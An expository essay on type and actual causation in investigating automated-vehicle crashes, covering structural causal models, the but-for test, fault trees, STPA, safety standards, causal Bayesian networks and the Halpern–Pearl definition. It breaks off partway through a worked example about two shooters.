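# Type and Actual Causation in Investigating Accidents of Automated Vehicles

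## Two causal questions about the same crash

Type causation holds between kinds of events, as in "distraction causes crashes." Actual causation holds between particular events that occurred, as in "this driver's distraction caused this crash last Tuesday." Road safety needs both, because safety engineers ask what causes crashes of a certain kind in order to prevent more of them, while investigators ask what caused a particular crash.

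Depending on the field, type causation is also called general causation, and actual causation is also called token, singular or specific causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of a type claim and "The drought caused the famine" as an example of a token claim. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who wrote *Actual Causality* (2016), worked with Judea Pearl to develop an account of actual causation that *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes as still the most influential. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) describes type claims as "general statements", such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and says they are perhaps the ones scientists care about most. It says that actual causality "focuses on particular events".

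Halpern's survey talk *Actual Causality* uses a car accident as an example of a particular event. It was pouring with rain, the driver was drunk, and the car's brakes were faulty. The driver admits the rain and the drinking but insists that the brakes caused the accident, and adds "so I'm suing GM". This claim is about a single accident. Even if GM's lawyers proved that wet roads and alcohol cause many crashes, the driver might still be right about this one. A road authority with money for either better drainage or more brake inspections would learn very little from the verdict.

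Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, illustrate both questions with a driver who texts. Researchers notice that texting at the wheel correlates with accidents. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, and an unknown third factor may produce it, so they investigate further and conclude that texting causes accidents, at least with some probability. Later they find that it does so by distracting drivers. This helps engineers, because reducing distraction may prevent crashes even among people who keep texting. These findings all concern type causation. Then a driver called Alice crashes while texting and distracted. How often texting leads to a crash no longer matters, since the crash has happened. Kacianka and Pretschner put the facts of Alice's case into the general model and reason back to the cause, which in their example is Alice's distraction.

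Type causal claims are general and actual causal claims concern a single case, though many authors describe the difference as one of direction in time. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), who study a simulated self-driving car in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, call type causality forward-looking and actual causality backward-looking. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) treats forward-looking notions as suited to the design of a system and backward-looking ones as suited to the post-mortem. This is a good rule of thumb, because engineers mostly plan for many vehicles and investigators mostly study one past event. But as *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out, whether a question is general or singular is separate from whether it is prospective or retrospective. For example, "Will this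 car crash tonight if nobody fixes its brakes?" is about the future but concerns a single car, while "Why did crashes on this road double last winter?" is about the past but concerns many cars.

Some philosophers hold that type causation is a relation in its own right. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take "drowsy driving causes crashes" to be only a generalization over the particular crashes that drowsiness caused. On either view, the general claim doesn't establish what caused a particular crash. If a truck hits a drowsy driver stopped at a red light from behind, for example, the driver's drowsiness had nothing to do with the crash.

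### A structural causal model of the crash

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl divide the variables into exogenous variables, here called outside variables, and endogenous variables, here called inside variables. Outside variables get their values from factors that the model doesn't explain. Each inside variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A model M consists of a set U of outside variables, a set V of inside variables, the possible values of each variable, and a set F of functions, one for each member of V.

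Halpern's accident needs only four inside variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- R: the road is wet
- D: the driver is drunk
- B: the brakes are faulty
- C: the car crashes

The outside variables stand for whatever lies behind the rain, the drinking and the state of the brakes: a weather front, a party, a skipped service. Their values can be written as a list of three digits, u = (u1, u2, u3). The equations are then

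R = u1
D = u2
B = u3
C = B AND (R OR D)

Halpern gives no equations for this story, so the last line is an invention for the sake of the example. It amounts to a supposition about one car on one hill. Faulty brakes will still stop the car if the road is dry and the driver sober, but not if the road is wet or the driver drunk, and sound brakes will stop it in any case. (That is kinder to drunk drivers than the real world is, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

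Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in these lines to an assignment in a programming language. Unlike in algebra, the right-hand side determines the left, and not the other way round. Faulty brakes can cause a crash, but staging a crash with a tow truck would not make the brakes faulty. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which someone could change without affecting the others.

A context is a setting of the outside variables, that is, the facts of one occasion. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term "causal setting" for a model together with a context. On the night of the accident the context was (1, 1, 1). The model has no feedback, since no variable influences itself through a loop, so the equations have exactly one solution and anyone can find it by working down the list. R, D and B each come out as 1.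 Then

C = 1 AND (1 OR 1) = 1

and the car crashes, as it did.

### Intervention and the but-for test

To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeler intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen constant. The other equations and the context stay the same. In Halpern's notation, [B ← 0] sets the brakes to "sound".

With B = 0 in place of B = u3, the rain still falls and the driver is still drunk, because neither R nor D depends on B. The last equation becomes

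C = 0 AND (1 OR 1) = 0

If the brakes had been sound, there would have been no crash. In symbols, this is (M, u) ⊨ [B ← 0](C = 0), which means that in model M and context u, C equals 0 after an intervention sets B to 0.

This calculation is the but-for test, which lawyers also call *sine qua non*. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. Structural equations add a definite procedure for working out whether the outcome would have occurred without the event. In these terms, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both hold in the context and setting X to some other value x′ removes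 the outcome.

By this test, the faulty brakes caused the accident, but the rain and the drinking did not. With R set to 0, the last equation still gives C = 1 AND (0 OR 1) = 1 because the driver was drunk. With D set to 0, C is again 1 because the road was wet. So under this equation, the but-for result favors the driver over GM.

Whether the drinking is a but-for cause depends on the weather, though. Suppose the same driver had taken the same car down the same hill on a dry night. The equations stay the same, but the context is now (0, 1, 1). The car still crashes, since C = 1 AND (0 OR 1) = 1. Setting D to 0 gives C = 1 AND (0 OR 0) = 0, so on a dry night the drinking is a but-for cause alongside the brakes.

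| Road | Driver | Brakes | Outcome | But-for causes of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | drunk | faulty | crash | brakes |
| wet | sober | faulty | crash | brakes, rain |
| dry | drunk | faulty | crash | brakes, drinking |
| dry | sober | faulty | no crash | – |
| either | either | sound | no crash | – |

The top row may look suspicious. Neither rain nor drink counts as a cause because the other was also present, yet the car would have stopped if both had been absent. A test that changes one event at a time cannot detect this. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) take the but-for idea as the key intuition behind their definition of causation but note that it does not suffice as a definition by itself. The test can miss causes, but Halpern proved that every but-for cause also counts as a cause under all three versions of the fuller definition that grew out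 of his work with Pearl. An investigator who has found a but-for cause can therefore keep it, and the remaining question is which other causes to add.

### What the equations tell without a context

The equation for C applies to every trip down the hill rather than to a particular night, and it is enough to establish some type claims. Rain can cause crashes here because in one context, the second row of the table, drying the road would prevent a crash. Drinking can cause crashes too, but neither rain nor drinking can if the brakes are sound.

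How much each factor matters across many trips depends on how often each context occurs, as well as on the equations. In Halpern and Pearl's models, the outside variables include enough of the background to make every equation deterministic, so chance is represented by a probability distribution over contexts. In an invented example, the road is wet on 20 percent of trips, the driver is drunk on 5 percent, and the brakes are faulty on 1 percent, with the three conditions independent. The table below gives the expected number of crashes in 10,000 trips when an intervention sets one variable to the same value on every trip and leaves the others to vary as usual.

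| Factor | Present on every trip | Absent on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 100 | 5 |
| Drunk driver | 100 | 20 |
| Faulty brakes | 2,400 | 0 |

In the wet-road row, if every road is wet, the car crashes whenever the brakes are faulty, which happens on 1 percent of 10,000 trips, or 100. If every road is dry, it crashes only when the brakes are faulty and the driver is drunk, which happens on 5 percent of those 100 trips, or 5.

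An engineer with these figures would say that rain causes crashes on this hill and that its effect is large, since it multiplies the risk by twenty. Measured as a difference, the effect is less than one percentage point. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* gives the same warning about smoking and lung cancer, where a ratio makes the effect look large and a difference makes it look modest. On the night at issue in the lawsuit, however, the rain was not a but-for cause of anything. The engineer's claim and this verdict are both correct, and they come from the same four equations. The engineer's figure averages over all the contexts, while the verdict about the accident uses one.

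Averages also hide the single case in another way. Rain adds 95 crashes per 10,000 trips, or 0.0095 per trip, but its effect is not 0.0095 on any actual trip. On the 95 trips with faulty brakes and a sober driver, the car crashes if the road is wet and stops if it is dry, while on the other 9,905 rain makes no difference. Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) build on this gap in *From Type to Token*. They say structural equations are type-level because the same function applies to every individual, and that the quantities researchers usually compute from them are population averages. They would rather represent the single case with Petri nets, which track individual tokens as they move through a network. But they concede that fixing the outside variables at U = u gives the effect for one individual within the ordinary framework, and they describe their disagreement with it as one of emphasis.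 For crash investigation, this concession matters more than their objection, because an investigator fixes U = u by establishing that it rained, that the driver had been drinking and that the brakes were faulty.

Halpern and Pearl consider the objection that their procedure is circular, since it explains causes with a model that already contains causes. They answer that they never meant to reduce causation to something else. They use the general knowledge in the model, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to answer a question about a single event, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. That seems right, but it means that anyone who gets the general knowledge wrong will also get the single case wrong, however good the evidence about that fire.

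It also helps with an apparent conflict in the literature. Elimelech and colleagues say that the type-causal framework does not suit the explanation of specific and possibly rare failures, whereas Kacianka and Pretschner start from a type-level model and work backward. But the framework that Elimelech and colleagues reject consists of statistical models, which researchers derive from past experience to make predictions. Like Kacianka and Pretschner, they use structural equations and add a context. Kacianka and Pretschner go further and assume that a good model for prediction is also good for explaining a single case. This assumption is substantial, and the definitions do not guarantee it.

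### Driver assistance, automated driving and test vehicles

Halpern's accident had one driver, but in a crash of an automated vehicle it is often unclear who or what was driving. Three arrangements are easy to confuse. Driver assistance steers, brakes or keeps its distance while a human constantly supervises it and remains the driver. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, such as on certain streets in fair weather, and nobody has to watch the road while those conditions hold. The engineering society SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Driver assistance ends at level 2, and automated driving systems begin at level 3, where a human must still take over on request. A test vehicle with a safety driver has an automated driving system that its developers do not yet trust on its own, so they put a person behind the wheel to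 watch it and step in when it errs. The Uber car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 was a test vehicle with a safety driver.

In a structural causal model the arrangement shows up in the equation for the crash. Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the road, and let S = 1 if the system brakes in time and H = 1 if the human does. In a test vehicle whose safety driver can take over at any moment,

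C = (NOT S) AND (NOT H)

and if neither of them brakes, each failure is a but-for cause of the collision. In a vehicle that gives its passenger no means of braking, the equation is C = NOT S. H has dropped out, no intervention on it changes C in any context, and the passenger's inattention cannot have caused the crash.

Kacianka and Pretschner compare three designs: the human can always take over, the machine can override the human, or the human has no influence on the car. They stress that leaving out the arrow between two variables is a strong assumption, because it excludes any causal connection between them. An investigator therefore has to find out how the car's controls worked before writing the equation for C, and then establish what the person in the seat was doing.

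## Type causation in safety engineering

Engineers have to write equations like these before any crash has happened. Working from a design, with no particular night, road or driver, they try to work out which faults and conditions would lead to a collision. Suppose a test vehicle has software, a human supervisor, and a separate backup system that should brake for a pedestrian if neither of the other two does. Safety engineers have three established methods for finding out how such an arrangement can fail, and each leads to a different kind of type claim.

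### Failure modes, fault trees and unsafe control

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing every component and the ways each can fail. A camera, for example, can go dark, freeze on an old image or deliver its images late. They trace the effects of each failure upward, first on neighboring components and then on the whole vehicle, and note what could cause the failure and how it could be detected. In the traditional scheme, they then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

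Each row of the finished table is a claim such as "a frozen camera image causes late braking." In a structural causal model, this is a prediction about an intervention that sets one component to "failed" and leaves the rest working as designed. The method's weakness is that it considers only one failure at a time. In the test vehicle, no single failure leads to a collision, because the other two defenses still work. An analyst who goes strictly row by row will correctly find no failure that kills a pedestrian, but this offers little reassurance because combinations of failures remain unexamined.

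Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its possible causes. Engineers start with the accident, called the "top event", and ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause those events, until they reach "basic events" that they don't break down further. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with a canal lock in Utrecht that has a doorbell for fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring the bell when fish are waiting, and the lock operator can watch the same pictures. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act.

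A cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for the top event, so the accident follows whenever all of them occur. The set is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The fish lock has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the power failure, and the other contains the inattentive public and the inattentive operator. The test vehicle's fault tree has a single AND gate and therefore only one minimal cut set: perception misses the pedestrian, the supervisor is inattentive, and backup braking is unavailable.

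System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, who argued that many accidents happen without any part breaking. It has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback is returned. Next, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe to omit a command, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how a controller could come to do any of these unsafe things.

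For the test vehicle, one unsafe case is that the supervisor doesn't brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path. This might happen because the dashboard shows a calm green road and the supervisor assumes that the software is handling the situation, even though the display and brakes work and the supervisor is awake. The analysis therefore supports the claim that a mismatch between controllers can cause a collision. A list of broken parts, or a tree built from one, would not contain this claim. STPA yields no probabilities, but some researchers are trying to add quantitative methods. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining STPA with structural causal models, in this case for a hydrogen-powered rail system.

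### Malfunctions, and hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, one of two international standards in this area, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Its second edition appeared in 2018. For each hazard, manufacturers must judge how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the people involved could still control it. Together these ratings give an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strictly the manufacturer has to design, analyze and test the system. For random hardware faults at level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

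ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera losing power. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). For example, a car whose camera works perfectly may fail to stop for a person in a wheelchair because its software's training data contained hardly any people in wheelchairs. Manufacturers must look for insufficiencies in the design and the conditions that trigger them, evaluate the risk, and change the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They must also give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including in scenarios that nobody anticipated.

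*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) describes the causal chain behind the SOTIF standard. The design has an insufficiency from the start, such as poor detection of wheelchairs. On the road, a triggering condition such as low sun activates the insufficiency, and the car behaves hazardously by keeping its speed. If someone in a wheelchair is crossing at that moment, the hazard becomes a hazardous event, which ends in harm if nobody gains control of it. The standard's definition of a triggering condition also includes conditions that leave the system unable to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse. A supervisor looking at a phone would likely count as such misuse.

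*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) notes that both standards recommend methods such as fault trees and STPA. Neurohr considers these methods adequate for qualitative expert judgment but sees problems with assigning probabilities to the causal chain.

### Five crashes in a million encounters

Suppose that perception misses the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters, that the supervisor is inattentive 10 percent of the time, and that backup braking is unavailable 5 percent of the time. (These figures are invented. So is the assumption that an attentive supervisor or a working backup always stops the car.) Write M for the miss, I for the inattention, B for the missing backup and C for the crash. The tree then gives

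C = M AND I AND B

P(C) = 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.000005

or 5 crashes in a million encounters, provided that the three events are independent. If the developers disable the backup, B is true every time and the figure becomes 0.001 × 0.10 × 1, or 100 in a million. The risk has risen by a factor of twenty, although the same software still makes the same mistakes. (Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision avoidance system in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.)

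The same calculation for each basic event gives this table, again in crashes per million encounters.

| Basic event | Probability | If it always occurs | If it never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception misses the pedestrian | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0 |
| Supervisor inattentive | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| Backup unavailable | 5% | 100 | 0 |

Engineers use such figures to rank basic events. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) discusses two of the usual measures. The Birnbaum importance of an independent event is the difference between the last two columns. It ranks perception far ahead, but it doesn't depend on how often perception fails. The risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the event never occurred. Here it is 5 divided by 0 for all three events, so it is infinite and can't be used to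 rank them. Both measures are correct for the tree, but a manager with money for one improvement would still want to know what each improvement costs and how much it could achieve.

The more serious trouble lies in the multiplication. Suppose that supervisors watch the road less closely as the automation gets better, because they hardly ever see it fail. The developers now halve the miss rate to 1 in 2,000. With inattention still at 10 percent, the tree predicts 2.5 crashes per million encounters. But if inattention rises to 30 percent after some weeks of faultless driving, the true figure is

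0.0005 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0000075

or 7.5 per million. The better software has led to half again as many crashes as the worse software did. A large enough improvement is safe from this effect. If the developers cut the miss rate tenfold and the supervisors stopped watching altogether, the result would be 0.0001 × 1 × 0.05, which is the old 5 per million.

An engineer can correct the number by measuring the supervisors' attention again after the update, but nothing in the tree indicates a need to do so, because a basic event has no inputs. An ordinary fault tree also contains no negation, so it can only represent failures that lead to further failures, while here the absence of failures causes the inattention. To represent this, the engineer needs an arrow from the quality of the software to the supervisor, which a fault tree does not allow.

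### Observing a condition and setting it

Dependence can also come from a shared influence, as when both the software and the supervisor do worse at night. Suppose a fifth of the encounters happen at night, when perception misses 4 pedestrians in 1,000 and the supervisor is inattentive 30 percent of the time. By day, perception misses 1 in 4,000 and the supervisor is inattentive 5 percent of the time. The overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000 and overall inattention is still 10 percent, but the crash rate rises from 5 to 12.5 per million because misses and inattention are both more common at night.

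This makes it necessary to separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. P(crash | x) is the share of crashes among those encounters in which a variable X happened to have the value x. P(crash | do(x)) is the probability of a crash if an intervention sets X to x in every encounter, while everything that doesn't depend on X goes on as before. The average causal effect of x, compared with some other value x′, is

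P(crash | do(x)) − P(crash | do(x′))

The crash figures for Halpern's hill were of this second, interventional kind.

In the test vehicle, inattention leads to 200 crashes per million encounters at night (0.004 × 0.05) and to 12.5 per million by day (0.00025 × 0.05). An analyst who looks through the records for encounters with an inattentive supervisor will find that 60 percent of them took place at night. The crash rate among them is therefore

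P(crash | inattentive) = 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 125 per million

If an intervention made every supervisor inattentive, only 20 percent of the encounters would be at night, as usual, and

P(crash | do(inattentive)) = 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 50 per million

In this example, an attentive supervisor always prevents the crash, so the average causal effect of inattention is 50 per million. The estimate from the correlation is 125 per million because it includes some of the harm done by darkness.

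The second calculation uses only observed frequencies. It averages the crash rates at night and during the day, weighted by how common night and day are overall. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for telling when a causal graph allows such a calculation and which variables to adjust for. Both depend on the graph. If tired supervisors also tend to get the worst-maintained cars, adjusting for the time of day is not enough, and no amount of data on night and day will reveal this.

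Gansch and colleagues show that mistaking correlation for causation can lead engineers to add a safety measure that makes a system less safe. In their illustrative figures for a camera, the software misses 4.8 percent of objects in bright images, against 5.5 percent overall. But images are mostly bright because the sun is shining, and sunshine helps detection for other reasons. Making every image bright without changing the weather raises the miss rate to 5.9 percent. An engineer who trusts the correlation will add a step that brightens the images, which raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. A step that shifts images toward medium brightness, chosen using the interventional figures, lowers it to 5.39 percent.

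Their result also explains why engineers could do without this distinction for so long. In a fault tree with independent basic events, nothing influences more than one basic event, so P(crash | x) equals P(crash | do(x)) and the traditional importance measures have a causal meaning. The equality fails when basic events share influences. Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network (a causal graph with a probability table for each variable) for a car that combines two sensors. The first sensor performs poorly with occluded and small objects, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. In the network, dense traffic also makes occlusion more likely, so it affects both sensors.

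Misses are 2.49 times rarer in encounters that happen to have no occlusion than they are overall. Removing occlusion would make them only 1.97 times rarer, because encounters without occlusion also tend to have lighter traffic. The two models differ even more on dense traffic. Eliminating it prevents every miss in the fault tree but makes misses only 3.59 times rarer in the network, where the second sensor sometimes fails in light traffic too. The network also lets engineers divide the effect of dense traffic by path. About 82 percent of it runs through the second sensor alone and only 2 percent through occlusion and the first sensor alone, which suggests where to focus their effort. The data do not come from a real perception system, so the percentages apply only to this example, although the difference between the two methods matters beyond it.

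### Causal graphs of critical traffic

Crashes are so rare that collecting data on enough of them takes a long time. A group around the German Aerospace Center therefore studies *criticality*, roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation if it continues. They measure it with quantities available on every drive, such as how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They call a factor associated with higher criticality, such as heavy rain or a blocked view, a *criticality phenomenon*.

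*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr et al., 2024) describes how Babisch and colleagues searched the German accident database GIDAS for 166 candidate criticality phenomena. They could trace 116 of them in 15,417 urban accidents involving a passenger car. Occlusion was present in 2,978 of the accidents, or 22.9 percent after weighting. It ranked eighth, at 189 injury accidents per billion kilometers. Strong braking by another road user ranked first, at 476.

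This ranking orders phenomena by how often they were present in accidents that injured people. A high rank doesn't show that a phenomenon caused the accidents, since a feature all cars share, such as having wheels, would rank first. The group therefore uses the ranking only to decide which phenomena to examine for causes.

The next step is to draw a causal graph. In the graphs Koopmann and colleagues define, one variable represents whether the phenomenon is present, another is a measure of criticality, and arrows show every direct influence that the experts consider possible. Each graph covers only one class of situations, since a graph for all traffic would be unmanageable. Koopmann and colleagues want to use the graph to determine whether the known factors explain how the phenomenon arises, how strongly the phenomenon affects criticality, how much of the measured criticality it accounts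 for, and how much a given countermeasure would help.

In a small example, the phenomenon is heavy rain and the outcome is a long braking distance. Heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives an average causal effect of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5. If it never rained heavily, about 14 percent of the long braking distances would disappear. Heavy rain thus has quite a large effect when it falls, but it accounts for a modest share of long braking distances because it is not that common.

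The example also shows that comparing frequencies is not enough to check such a model. Koopmann and colleagues compare a model that they declare to be reality with one drawn by an imaginary expert, in which heavy rain has different causes. Both models produce heavy rain equally often, so only a measure that takes the dependencies into account detects the difference. An engineer who relied on the expert's graph could predict how often heavy rain occurs and still choose a countermeasure that has no effect.

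Their main example is reduced friction between tires and road, with a coefficient of at most 0.4. The graph runs from weather, temperature and road surface through tires, speed and planned maneuvers to the braking and steering that the car needs and has available. A program derived from the graph's shape alone nine variables that engineers would have to measure to isolate the effect of friction, including tire pressure, tire temperature, wheel slip and planned steering. They then represent a countermeasure as an intervention on the graph, such as preventing the car from driving when at least 10 millimeters of rain fall per hour at or below freezing. They leave measuring the size of friction's effect to future work. In the journal version, Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2025) narrowed the outcome to the Brake-Threat-Number, which compares the braking that a car needs with the braking that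 it can achieve.

A randomized trial would measure such an effect most directly, but researchers may not spread black ice on a public road, so Neurohr used simulation. A simulated car with a front camera met a cyclist who ignored its right of way, in 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather. Parked cars that blocked the view raised the average deceleration the car needed by 2.01 meters per second squared, from about 2.5 to about 4.5. Poor lighting added 0.85 compared with good lighting, and heavy rain had practically no effect (−0.03).

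The simulator, CARLA, did not implement the influence of rain that Neurohr wanted to measure, so that last number doesn't show that automated cars can ignore rain. He concluded that the simulation had failed on this point. An intervention in a simulator only has the consequences that somebody programmed into it, so a zero may mean either that a condition has no effect or that the simulator doesn't model its effect. The gap was obvious here because everyone knows that rain matters, but with a less familiar condition the zero might have been mistaken for a finding.

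Another approach is to infer the causal graph with an algorithm. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this from data collected on the driving system, because the system's true graph is often unknown. It can then estimate, for example, the average causal effect of a vehicle on the left side on whether a collision occurs. It also uses causal structure to judge how diverse a set of tests is. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to take only the probabilities from data, because they think experts are better at identifying mechanisms than at estimating probabilities. That seems safer for now, although experts can also be wrong about mechanisms, as in the example of the expert with the wrong causes of rain.

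The causal part of this research still consists mostly of methods. The accident figures from real roads are associations, and the causal effects come from invented tables or a simulator. An engineer can already use the graphs to decide what to measure, but can hardly use them to state how dangerous a wet road is for a particular automated car.

### After the crash

Better data would close that gap, but a risk analysis would still not show what caused a particular crash. Suppose that the test vehicle has hit a pedestrian, and add a ruptured brake line to its fault tree as another basic event, one that occurs in 1 of a million encounters and is enough by itself to cause a crash. The tree now has two minimal cut sets. With the original independent figures, the triple failure accounts for 5 crashes per million encounters and the brake line for 1, so before anyone inspects the car, the odds are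 5 to 1 that the triple failure caused the crash. Investigators then find a ruptured brake line, and the recordings show that the software had detected the pedestrian and the supervisor had pressed the pedal. This evidence rules out the triple failure, so the earlier odds are as irrelevant as the general risk of texting was in Alice's case.

The twentyfold rise in risk from disabling the backup also does not establish that a working backup would have stopped the car on this occasion. The pedestrian may have stepped out from behind a van two meters ahead of the car, too late for any brake to prevent the crash. The tree has no basic event for this. The assumption that a working backup always prevents the crash is harmless enough in a rough estimate, but it would give the wrong answer in this case.

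In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi conclude that FMEA and fault trees differ fundamentally from assigning liability after a failure, in both approach and purpose. They are surely right about the purpose. The approaches are closer than they look, because Caltais and colleagues turn any ordinary fault tree into a structural causal model by reading its gates as equations, although the tree does not supply a context. Kacianka and Pretschner likewise suggest drawing parts of the causal model needed for an accountability inquiry from fault trees.

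Caltais and colleagues also connect the two kinds of answer by proving that if exactly the members of one minimal cut set occurred, each is an actual cause of the failure. The but-for test gives the same result. However, if the brake line ruptured when perception had also missed the pedestrian, the supervisor was looking away and the backup was off, no single event passes the but-for test, just as neither the rain nor the drinking did on Halpern's hill. But all four events are causes of the crash under two of the three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition.

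## The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

When four failures occur together and the but-for test counts none of them as a cause, the test has missed something, since the car did hit the pedestrian. The Halpern–Pearl definition keeps the but-for idea but lets the investigator set some other variables to fixed values while changing the candidate cause. It has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, which differ mainly in which values those other variables may take.

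### Two arsonists and two rock throwers

In overdetermination, two or more events occur and each is enough for the outcome. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If the forest burns down only when both matches are lit, either arsonist could have saved it by staying at home, and each match is a but-for cause. Now suppose that one match is enough. With M1 and M2 for the matches and FB for "the forest burns",

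FB = M1 OR M2

Either match alone would have burned the forest, so removing just one would not have prevented it. By the but-for test, neither arsonist caused the fire.

In preemption, one event produces the outcome and thereby keeps a backup cause from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle, because Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. The same could happen on the road if two cars run a red light and the first hits a pedestrian whom the second would have hit a moment later.

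The arsonists are on a par, but Suzy and Billy are not, so a definition has to count Suzy's throw and leave out Billy's. It can't do this from the equation BS = ST OR BT (the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws), because that has the same form as the arsonists' equation. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle:

SH = ST
BH = BT AND (NOT SH)
BS = SH OR BH

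Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and hers has not already hit. In the story, both throw (ST and BT are 1), Suzy's rock hits (SH is 1), Billy's does not (BH is 0), and the bottle shatters (BS is 1). Anyone who had watched would blame Suzy because Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

### The modified definition of 2015

The 2015 version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, turns this reason into a rule. X = x, where X can be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome in model M and context u if it meets three conditions.

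1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set W of inside variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears when X takes some other value x′ while every variable in W keeps its actual value.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller selection of variables from X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w](no outcome), where w denotes the actual values of W. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause satisfies the condition.

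For Suzy, let W contain only BH. Set ST to 0 and keep BH at 0, the value it actually had. Then SH = 0, and

BS = 0 OR 0 = 0

so the bottle survives and Suzy's throw is a cause. The imagined situation is odd, since Billy throws with perfect aim, no other rock is in the way, and still he misses. But it doesn't have to be likely. Keeping BH at 0 takes the backup out of play, which leaves only the route that the actual events followed, and along that route everything depended on Suzy.

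Billy's throw does not meet the definition of an actual cause of the bottle breaking. If BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits, and no choice of W changes this, because every variable that could be frozen has an actual value compatible with a broken bottle.

The definition gives a different result for the arsonists. An investigator testing the first match may hold the second fixed only as it actually was, lit, and the forest then burns anyway. The fire is prevented only if both matches change. The cause is therefore the pair M1 = 1 and M2 = 1, and Halpern calls each match "part of a cause". In the lawsuit against GM, the faulty brakes are a cause by themselves, and the wet road and the driver's drinking together form a second cause. The driver can still sue GM but can no longer claim that the drinking played no part in the accident.

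The third condition requires that a cause include nothing unnecessary. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

### Why there are three versions

The 2001 version allows W to take any values, including values it never had. To test whether the first match is a cause, the investigator may therefore suppose that nobody lit the second. The forest then burns if and only if the first match is lit, so the first match is a cause on its own. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause on its own.

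This freedom would also make Billy's throw count as a cause, because if Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle breaks would depend on his throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that the outcome occur when the candidate is back at its actual value and W is still at its supposed values, and that it still occur if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. The first arsonist meets this condition because one lit match is enough to burn the forest. Billy does not, because if he throws and Suzy does not, but BH returns to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole.

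Hopkins and Pearl found a hole in the safeguard in 2003. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man fires a gun of his own. With L for the loading, S for the second man's shot, T for the third man's and D for the death,

D = (L AND S) OR T

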